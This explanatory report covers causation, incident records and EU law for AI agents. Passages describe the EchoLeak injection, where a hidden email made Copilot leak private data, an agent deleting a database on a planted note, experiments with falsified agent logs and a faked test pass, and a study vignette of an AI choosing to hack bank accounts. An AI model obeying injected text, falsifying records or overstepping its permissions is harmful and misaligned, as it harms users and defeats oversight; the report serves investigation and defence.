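This also helps with intervening acts, where someone else's conduct comes between a mistake and the harm. Suppose Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Hart and Honoré observed that the law treats Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he did it maliciously.

Halpern and Hitchcock rank Bob's carelessness as the least abnormal, followed by Anne's negligence and then Bob's malice. To show that Anne was a cause, they consider a world where she took care and Bob acted as he did. To show that Bob was a cause, they consider a world where he did nothing wrong and Anne was still negligent. The person whose world is more normal is the better cause. That is Anne if Bob was careless, because a world with only his carelessness is more normal than one with only her negligence, and it is Bob if he was malicious.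 Even then, Anne remains a weaker cause in their account, whereas the legal rule they describe releases her completely.

The retailer's lost database could fit this pattern, with the vendor in Anne's place and the author of the misleading note in Bob's. If a contractor carelessly let the note go out of date, the missing confirmation step looks like a better cause than the contractor's carelessness. But an attacker who planted the note would look like a better cause than the missing step. The retailer could reply that attacks on agents are common enough for a vendor to expect them, and that selling an agent without protection is more abnormal than the attack.

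The same approach can explain why remote causes seem weaker. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a match ignites a cask of rum, which burns down a ship, which ruins an insurance executive, who commits suicide. The match leads to the death only if there is rum nearby, other flammable material, an insurance policy and an unstable executive. The financial loss depends only on the executive being unstable, so it is the better cause. By this account, the more unusual conditions a cause depends on, the weaker it is, and distance itself doesn't matter. This can help investigators decide how far back to go.

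Halpern and Hitchcock accept that norms make judgments about actual causes subjective. They don't accept this for the equations, which describe what would happen under each intervention and can be right or wrong. Halpern admits that an analyst can defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. An expert who relies on a ranking should therefore have to defend it, for example by citing a safety standard or evidence of industry practice.

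### Can opposing experts both be right?

Even without norms, the verdict depends on which variables an expert includes. In the crash model above, the disabled brakes were a cause. An expert for the technician's employer might point out that the car never detected the truck and so never tried to brake. The expert might then add two variables to the model, with R = 1 if the car requests braking and F = 1 if the brakes fail to respond to a request.

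R = 1 − S  
F = 1 if R = 1 and B = 1; otherwise 0  
C = 1 if R = 0 or F = 1; otherwise 0

In the actual crash, S, B and C are 1, while R and F are 0. To show that the disabled brakes were a cause, we suppose that the sensor had worked. There is then a crash only if the brakes are disabled. But AC2(b) allows F to return to its actual value, 0, because in reality the brakes never failed to respond to a request. With F at 0 there is no crash, so the disabled brakes fail the condition, as the cleanup job did. Their degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0, while the sensor's failure is still a cause.

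The two models imply the same outcomes for repairing the sensor, the brakes or both, so more data about those repairs would not settle the dispute. Neither expert has made a mistake. The longer model arguably describes this crash better because it includes a relevant fact that the other omits, but the definition has no rule for choosing between them.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the range of values each variable can take. In an example of Wright's, one defendant releases 15 units of effluent and another releases 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only release all 15 units or none, the smaller release is not a cause, because the injury happens anyway at 15 and the other 13 units are too few at 0. But if the larger polluter could have released 4 units, the smaller release would have made the difference, so it is a cause. To decide, a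 court would have to find out whether the larger polluter could have released only part of its effluent.

Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model better represents the world. That is reasonable if experts publish their variables, equations and assumptions so that the other side can challenge them. But because the result depends on the model, a court should not treat "the algorithm found that the brakes were not a cause" as a finding of fact. The choice of model matters less to a safety board, which would want both the sensor and the brakes fixed under either one.

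The examples so far also assume that the equations are known. For an AI agent that may act differently each time, someone would first have to estimate them, perhaps by rerunning the incident.

### How people judge users, developers and AI

Juries assign causality without structural equations, so it matters how people do this. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of people from the UK or the US, one with 50 participants and the others with about 160 each. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts and caused millions of dollars in losses. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the outcome, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without each party.

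The table gives average causality ratings from the studies that varied the AI's autonomy and added a developer.

| Scenario | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | – |
| User asks for money; the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | – |
| AI decides on its own to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | – |
| User orders the hack; developer had ignored warnings from its own tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |
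| AI decides to hack; developer had tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Participants mostly saw whoever had decided on the hacking as more of a cause, even when that party was further from the harm. Giving the AI its own goal as well made no significant difference. When the user had ordered the hack, participants thought it was about as unlikely to have happened without the user (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22), but they still rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. They were evidently using more than the but-for test to judge causes, as Halpern and Hitchcock would expect.

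Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that the AI gave instructions and a person did the hacking. When the AI ordered the hack, participants rated the person 84 and the AI 56. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, they rated the person 93 and the AI 27. Before the reversal, a human user who made the same vague request had received 51. People therefore attributed more to a human than to an AI in the same position.

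The developer's high ratings are the most relevant result for product cases. Participants rated a developer that had tested too little about as high as the AI that chose to hack, and the 8-point difference was not statistically significant. They blamed the developer more than the AI (82 versus 68), so they did not treat the AI's autonomy as an excuse for the company that built it.

Carro and Lagnado also report that adding the developer to the story lowered the user's causality rating from 51 to 38 and left the AI's unchanged. This result is less convincing because only the story without the developer mentioned that the user wanted money for a political campaign. The first study's story had neither the campaign nor the developer, and the user's rating there was 42, so the drop from that baseline is only 4 points. In the story with the developer, the user also left the AI unsupervised, which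 might have raised the user's rating.

How the story described the AI had a larger effect. In the last study, the story divided the system into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the tool received 78, the language model 69 and the user only 25. In the first study, the user had received 42 after making the same request. These participants answered alone, without legal instructions or opposing lawyers, so real juries may behave differently. But if the effect also occurs in court, an expert who presents an agent as several components could reduce the user's apparent role without changing any facts about the incident.

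## What must an AI agent's records contain?

In the cleanup job example, one line in a log could show whether the agent or the job removed the file, if someone kept the log. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out which records of an agent are worth keeping by asking what evidence would test each possible cause of an incident.

### Causes and the records that test them

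Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three kinds. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, its training methods, its scaffolding, and its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors are specific to a task, such as how the user described it, which tools the agent had and what information it came across. One example is a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants in a web page or email to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions.

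Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handled its inputs. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (an observation error), or fail to recognize that subscriptions need recurring billing (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution). The term describes visible flaws in behavior and does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

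In this framework, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. It categorizes the software's mistakes more clearly than HFACS does. But it has no separate category for a company's decisions, such as Uber's choice to put one safety driver in each car, so an investigator would need other records to trace them.

The table condenses the list of records that Ezell and colleagues recommend, and shows which kinds of cause each can help to test.

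| Record | System | Contextual | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | | |
| Logs of each scaffolding component | Yes | | |
| System documentation, change logs and code | Yes | | |
| User's prompts, and outside information the agent read | | Yes | |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | | Yes | |
| Chain of thought, responses and actions, with timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
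| Exact settings, and access to the model (mainly for running the incident again) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An investigator might consider three explanations for the retailer's lost database. The cause would be a system factor if the scaffolding cut the date off the contractor's note before passing it to the model. It would be contextual if the note was out of date and nothing nearby contradicted it. It would be a cognitive error if the model received the date, along with signs that customers were using the database, and ordered the deletion anyway.

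If a log saved only the file's contents and the final command, an investigator could not tell these explanations apart. The investigator would also need the exact text that reached the model, so it matters that developers log each component separately.

The framework links prompts and outside information only to contextual factors, which seems too narrow. Nobody can show that an agent overlooked a warning unless there is a record of the warning. The agent's inputs and actions are more reliable evidence than its chain of thought, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

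### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose private data, even if the user clicked on nothing. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, further problems emerged in May, and the public learned of the flaw on June 11, after Microsoft had fixed it.

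The official description in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, is a single sentence saying that command injection in Copilot let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. It gives no version number. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US standards agency NIST rated it 7.5. Both judged that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. They differed on whether the effects reached beyond Copilot and whether an attacker could also alter data.

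Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that Copilot's scaffolding had not stopped the malicious email or the disclosure, and that Copilot had access to an inbox to which anyone could send such an email. They could not establish why the defenses failed. The table lists the questions that remained open.

| Open question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Did the filters miss the email, or flag it and let it through? | Each filter's input and result |
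| Did the model mistake the hidden text for the user's request, or recognize it as foreign and comply anyway? | The complete prompt and the chain of thought |
| Which other emails would have worked? | Access to the vulnerable version for testing |
| Did the final fix close the gaps that April's attempt had left? | Change logs for the defenses, and access to both versions |
| Did anyone use the flaw against a customer? | Customers' activity logs from before the fix |

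Microsoft told Goldman that customers were unaffected. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Aim cofounder Adir Gruss said that Copilot's default configuration had left most organizations at risk, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them. How reassuring this is depends on whether an attack would have left evidence in the logs.

According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry in Copilot's audit log identifies the user, the time, the model version, and the files and emails that Copilot accessed. It lists the messages between the user and Copilot by number but omits their text, which administrators may be able to see in Microsoft's separate data-security tools. An investigator could therefore see that Copilot had opened a stranger's email and then a confidential file, but would need the text of the messages to tell whether the email had caused Copilot to disclose the file's contents.

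The log also records whether Copilot detected a prompt injection in each item. A value of "false" can mean that the item was harmless or that the detector missed an attack. EchoLeak got past Copilot's defenses, so an attack of that kind could easily appear as "false".

Copilot audit entries last 180 days by default, according to the logging guide *Control 3.1*. A customer who heard about EchoLeak on June 11, 2025 could therefore have searched back to December 13, 2024, several weeks before Aim found the flaw. With only 30 days of entries, the customer could have searched back to May 12 and would have missed the whole period before Microsoft's first attempted fix.

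Public advisories have not become much more informative. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* again uses only one sentence to describe the flaw, a later one in Copilot that could also disclose information. It adds that Microsoft has fully mitigated the problem and customers need not act. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* gives customers the same assurance. Customers can learn from these advisories whether they need to install an update, but not what went wrong.

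### What it takes to run an incident again

A log can show that the retailer's agent issued a deletion command. An investigator may have to rerun the task without the contractor's note to find out whether the agent would still have issued the command, and a rerun requires more than the log.

To rerun the model, an investigator needs its complete input, word for word, its exact version, and its settings. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the random seed, the number from which the software generates that randomness. The investigator also needs the same scaffolding code, since a small change in how it assembles the prompt could change the result.

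An exact rerun also needs the tools to be in the same state. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a website's shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. For the retailer, that state would include the server's files and databases just before the deletion. The newest backup is nine days old, so the deletion destroyed part of what a rerun would need.

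Customers of a hosted product such as Copilot cannot keep an old version. Only Microsoft could have rerun EchoLeak on the vulnerable system, provided it had kept a copy. Version numbers and settings are rarely sensitive, and Ezell and colleagues think incident reports should include them. For code and direct access to a model, they suggest that developers let investigators work on site or through restricted connections.

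### Who holds the records, and for how long

Several organizations may each hold part of the records of a single run. In the retailer's case, the model provider may have the prompts and responses, the vendor has the scaffolding logs, and the retailer has the permissions and the database server's log. If the agent used an outside service, that company has its own records. The user may be the only source for some facts. For example, a browsing agent's screenshots may not show whether the user agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session.

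How the customer bought the model can affect who has the provider's copy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, any retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. When Claude operates a computer, the screenshots stay with the customer. An investigator may therefore need help from four or five parties, and then has to match their records by timestamps and identifiers.

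Some of the records may not last long. Anthropic says it deletes inputs and outputs from its programming interface (API) within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?* The exceptions include legal requirements, enforcing its usage policy, and services where the customer controls retention. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days unless the law requires longer, according to Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data*.

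Under its standard zero-retention agreement, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after it returns the answer. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse, so it might later know that a classifier flagged a request without being able to see the request.

These terms changed twice in 2026. From June 9, Anthropic required retention for certain models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Businesses objected, and the company announced an alternative less than three months later, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The Stack reported that the alternative lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and decide how long to keep it. As of December 2026, Anthropic still requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable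 5.2, unless a customer qualifies for this alternative or has special permission.

Leaving records with the customer instead of the provider is better for confidentiality, but the customer may be a party to the dispute. Retention periods also vary widely within one company. Transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' own machines last six years by default where Anthropic makes them available to an organization for compliance purposes.

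Thirty days is probably enough for a deleted database, which someone is likely to notice the next morning. It is too short for a data leak discovered after six months, or for a claimant who has not yet hired a lawyer. The claimants in *Benavides* recovered the crash data more than five years after the crash. The retailer's lawyers would have only weeks to ask the model provider to preserve its copy.

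Keeping all agent logs indefinitely would be risky, because they can contain personal data, business secrets and passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation begins. They suggest a longer period from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. This seems sensible, but it depends on someone recognizing the incident or the risk before the default period ends. Some companies also have a legal duty to keep logs for longer.

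### What a hash chain proves

Even a complete log is weak evidence if its owner could have edited it. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and changing the data even slightly produces a different string. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents are allowed to do, computes the hash of entry number *n* from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

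hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n − 1), n, contents of entry n)

SHA-256 is a standard method for computing hashes. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one included in entry 41, and if someone deletes it, the numbering has a gap.

However, a person who controls the whole log can edit entry 40 and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will look intact. To expose this, the operator has to regularly send the latest hash to a place it cannot alter, such as an independent timestamping service. A rewritten log would then not match the hash the service recorded. This protects only entries made before the last timestamp. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing such hashes on a blockchain, notes that a log run entirely by the operator still requires others to trust the operator.

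Hash chains can be compatible with privacy. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase an old prompt without breaking the chain. An investigator can still use the log to prove that the system allowed a particular action at a particular time, but loses the text that might have explained why the agent attempted it.

None of these protections shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's scaffolding and then made the scaffolding keep false records. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, but the chain still verified in all 28 runs.

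Records can also be wrong without sabotage. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, the scaffolding rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or errors in 33 of 365 unaltered records, nearly all from SWE-agent.

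Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. In one test, researchers altered one item in each of 115 records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The alterations were designed to be hard to spot, as they would be if someone were hiding evidence.

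### A second record

A better safeguard is a separate record that the scaffolding does not control. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program between the scaffolding and the model, and separately recorded which processes started and which files changed. They compared this outside record with the scaffolding's own. Anything found only in the outside record had been omitted from the scaffolding's record, and anything found only in the scaffolding's record had been invented or changed.

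In the study's cleanest test, the comparison rules were fixed before any of the recordings were made. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls also matched the outside record exactly. Such copies could expose an operator who had tampered with both of its own logs, but the provider would not keep them under a zero-retention agreement.

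Recording only what passes to and from the model is not enough. In another experiment, the researchers changed a software test's result from fail to pass before it reached either the model or the scaffolding's log. The record of the model's traffic therefore showed the false pass too. The process record still showed that the test program had ended with a failure, and it revealed the falsification in all 11 cases where one occurred. The experiments used short coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method would work for agents that run for days or use many outside services.

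Zhao (2026) uses an invented case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* to show how separate records help check a company's claims. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires permission from an authorization server for each email with an attachment. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window, and the gateway shows that it was sent. But the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission for it. This email alone disproves the claim that the agent followed the policy. The firm lost the server's log for another email during a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether a permission existed.

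The gateway also shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log shows three. The log's signature and hash chain are valid, but neither explains the fourth email. The agent may have sent it outside its normal route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

One well-documented exception can disprove a claim of this kind, but confirming it requires evidence that covers every relevant action and that neither the agent nor its operators could have changed. If the vendor of the retailer's agent claimed that a person approves every deletion, the most useful check would be to compare the database server's own log with approvals stored where the agent could not write. Even those approvals would not show whether the employee understood the request.

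### Standards in progress

Several groups are drafting standards for agent records, mostly through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common signed format for prompts, responses, tool calls, results and reasoning, which would let investigators combine traces from different companies. It recommends keeping these records for at least 12 months. The document is a draft dated February 2026, not a standard, and was due to expire in August.

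An IETF working group is drafting the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), which would require tamper-evident audit records. A related IETF draft describes signed records that link each permission to the request the agent sent. Another IETF draft is *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026).

More general standards are closer to completion. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international standard on AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) was at the final-draft stage and a European logging standard (prEN 18229-1) was awaiting approval.

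Most records in use are companies' own logs, such as Microsoft's for Copilot. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. They found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself, and a second model from another company also found none. Only three frameworks had an append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

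The drafts may also need more detail. Zhao points out that the minimum fields in AIMS include the action an agent requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. A log that met the minimum could therefore show that the retailer's agent asked to delete a database, but not which one.

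## What does the law require to be logged, and what follows if the record is missing?

Companies chose to keep most of the agent logs described so far. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will make some of them compulsory. A separate EU law lets courts presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026.

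### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. They fall on the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The risks include those to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Such a log may help explain a single incident, but Article 12 does not require it to.

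The provider has to work out which events are relevant, with one exception. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

If the police arrested the wrong person because of a false match, these fields would show which image the system had matched and who had confirmed the match. The law does not set out such a list for any other high-risk system.

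Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same rule for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If an employer uses an agent through the vendor's website, the vendor probably controls most of the logs. A third company that only supplies the underlying language model is normally neither provider nor deployer of the high-risk system, so neither article requires it to keep any logs. The vendor must have a written agreement with that supplier covering the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the law, and could use the agreement to secure the supplier's records.

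A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the fine does not compensate anyone for the missing evidence.

### When the duties start, and what they miss

The logging duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. Shortly before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

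Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If even one unit was sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A vendor that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could avoid Article 12 for some time. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by August 2030. Vendors update agents often, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, but the law does not settle this.

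Most road vehicles fall outside Article 12. They need type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it, and the AI Act leaves the regulation of type-approved products almost entirely to the laws written for them. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements, including Article 12, into account when it writes new rules for automated vehicles.

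The Omnibus moved machinery into the same category but gave the Commission a firmer instruction. By August 2028, the Commission must amend the machinery law to add health and safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on creating and keeping logs. Factory robots may therefore be subject to similar logging rules before cars are.

General-purpose agents are the other large gap, because a system's risk category depends mainly on its intended use. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a marked-up copy of the law, lists the high-risk uses in Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Tidying a company's servers is not one of them, so the vendor of the retailer's agent would have no duty under Article 12 to log the deletion of the database.

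If the retailer used the same agent to rank job applicants, the system would become high-risk, and the retailer could become the provider responsible for making it keep logs. The original vendor would then have to supply documentation, disclose known ways the system fails, and give the retailer technical access for testing. The vendor would not have to do any of this if it had clearly specified, for instance in its terms, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, but the retailer could still be responsible for the logging.

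### Recorders in automated vehicles

Vehicles have their own recording rules. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that the EU and many other countries apply, though the United States does not. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that drives within its lane until it asks the driver to take over. A car with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), in addition to any event data recorder.

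*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. The table compares the main events that each regulation requires a vehicle to record.

| Kind of event | UN Regulation 157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | System switched on or off; driver overrides; requests to take over | System switched on or off; requests to a remote operator, and the operator's input |
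| Danger | Emergency maneuvers; detected collisions; maneuvers to bring the car to a safe stop | The same |
| Faults | Severe failures of the system or the vehicle | Failures of the system or the vehicle |

According to meeting notes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party agreed that the DSSAD's primary purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was driving. Others could also use the data to decide liability.

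The record is therefore coarse. Each entry under Regulation 157 gives the event, the reason if there is one, the date, the time to the nearest second and the software version. Suppose the system asked a driver to take over at 14:03:10 and the car detected a collision at 14:03:14. If the clock drops fractions of a second, the driver had anywhere from three to five seconds. Whether the driver was at fault could depend on that difference. The entries also do not include what the sensors detected, which was the most useful part of Ford's log in the Philadelphia crash.

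The EU regulation would have helped more with the Austin school bus. A vehicle following it would have recorded when the software sent a question to the remote agent and when it received an answer. The regulation does not require a copy of what the agent could see. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026.

Regulation 157 requires the data to survive a crash and be readable through a standard connection, but leaves much of the detail on availability to national law. In *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA complained about the lack of common rules on availability, access and retrieval, and pointed out that some countries wanted extra data, such as the car's location. Investigators could therefore get different evidence from two identical cars in different countries. The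 UN's vehicle forum approved guidance on data storage for automated driving in 2025, according to IGARR's *United Nations* (2025), but guidance does not bind manufacturers.

### The standards that will fill in Article 12

For AI systems outside vehicles, standards will probably determine what a log contains more than Article 12 itself does. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). It reached its final draft in spring 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The European version is planned for publication on June 14, 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*), less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

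A companion European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), matters more for compliance. The European standards body CEN sent a draft to its members for comment in May. The German engineering association VDE explains that the EU intends it as a harmonized standard, which means providers that follow it can presume their systems meet Article 12.

Under the draft, providers use risk management to identify which events to log. This is a sensible way to keep logs manageable, but it works best for failures that someone foresaw. For example, the vendor of a coding agent might log every failed command but keep no copy of the text files the agent read, because nobody had considered that an old note could be a hazard.

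### Testing Article 12 on a hiring agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to screen 400 applications for a nursing supervisor job. The agent reads each résumé, searches the web for the applicant's work history and gives a score from 0 to 100. It recommends the 20 highest scorers for interviews, and a recruiter approves the list. The lowest score on the list is 70. A nurse with 12 years of experience scored 41 and was rejected. She suspects that the agent penalized the two years she spent at home with a child.

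The agent is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants. Its vendor could plausibly argue that a log complies with Article 12 if it holds the following for each application:

- an identifier for the run, with start and end times
- the versions of the model and scaffolding
- the application's reference number
- the score and recommendation
- any error messages
- whether and when the recruiter approved or changed the recommendation

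This log would be useful for monitoring. The hospital could match scores to applications and check whether applicants with career gaps scored lower than others with similar experience. If they did, that would be evidence of a general tendency, but it would not establish why this nurse was rejected.

| Causal question | What the minimal log shows | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the career gap lower her score? | The score | The complete prompt and settings, to run the case again without the gap |
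| Did the model receive her whole résumé? | No error message | The exact text that reached the model |
| Did the agent confuse her with someone of the same name? | Nothing | The web pages it retrieved |
| Did another applicant hide instructions to the agent in a résumé? | That applicant's high score | The other applications and prompts |
| Did the recruiter look at her application? | Approval of the whole list | A record of what the recruiter opened |

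Even a successful rerun might not establish that the gap caused her rejection. If removing the gap raised her score from 41 to 60, the agent had penalized the gap, but she still would not have made the list. The gap would be a but-for cause of her low score, but not of her rejection.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that system-level logs fall short of Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. It notes that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The legal text gives this argument some support, since a recruiter who approves everything unread is a risk to applicants' rights. But Article 12 requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and no court has yet interpreted it. Better records of the recruiter's work would help answer only the last question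 in the table.

A list like the one for biometric identification would have helped more, because it would have required the vendor to log the input that led to each rejection and the name of the person who checked it.

Discrimination law helps the nurse somewhat. Under EU rules, if an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose anything can count toward the presumption of discrimination. The six-month minimum is probably long enough for her if she acts promptly. In Germany, for example, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation from the employer and another three to sue.

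### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explicitly treats software as a product. Member states must write it into their own laws by December 9, 2026. As first published, it applied to products marketed after that date, and the old directive covered those marketed before it, so neither covered products marketed on the day itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

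A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it, but the ways to prove these points change.

Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must, on request, order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help with an agent trace that runs to thousands of lines. US claimants already have broad rights to discovery, but in many European countries this will be a substantial change.

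The directive also lists situations in which the court must presume part of the claimant's case.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
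| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A manufacturer that withheld a log could still try to show with other evidence that its product was safe.

The European Union's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, apply the second presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. A missing logging function can therefore support a finding of defect even if it did not cause the injury. The recitals also make the last presumption easier to use in AI cases, because a claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works.

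Under these rules, the court in *Benavides* would have had to presume a defect if Tesla had the crash file at its disposal and failed to disclose it. Tesla would also have been liable for all of the victims' compensable losses, because a third party's fault, here McGee's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of the money from him. But the directive provides only for compensation, so the $200 million in punitive damages would have needed another legal basis.

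### Who can use them

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used professionally. The incidents it covers overlap little with those the AI Act requires companies to log.

| Incident | Logging duty in the EU | Claim under the directive |
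|---|---|---|
| A driverless shuttle injures a pedestrian | Vehicle rules | Yes |
| The retailer's agent deletes its customer database | None under Article 12 | No, because the data are professional |
| A family's AI assistant deletes its photos | None under Article 12 | Yes |
| The hiring agent wrongly rejects the nurse | Article 12, from December 2027 | Not for the lost job |

The family could ask a court to order disclosure of the assistant's trace, but the vendor may never have saved one. The retailer would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on national negligence law, without the directive's presumptions.

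The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts in fault-based claims order the disclosure and preservation of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume in some cases that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### When the log no longer exists

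The presumption for failing to disclose evidence works best against a company that has the log and refuses to hand it over, and is less useful if the company has deleted it. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but usually no later than ten years after the product reached the market. Article 12 logs may last only six months, so a provider that deletes them in the seventh month may have obeyed the AI Act and have nothing to disclose.

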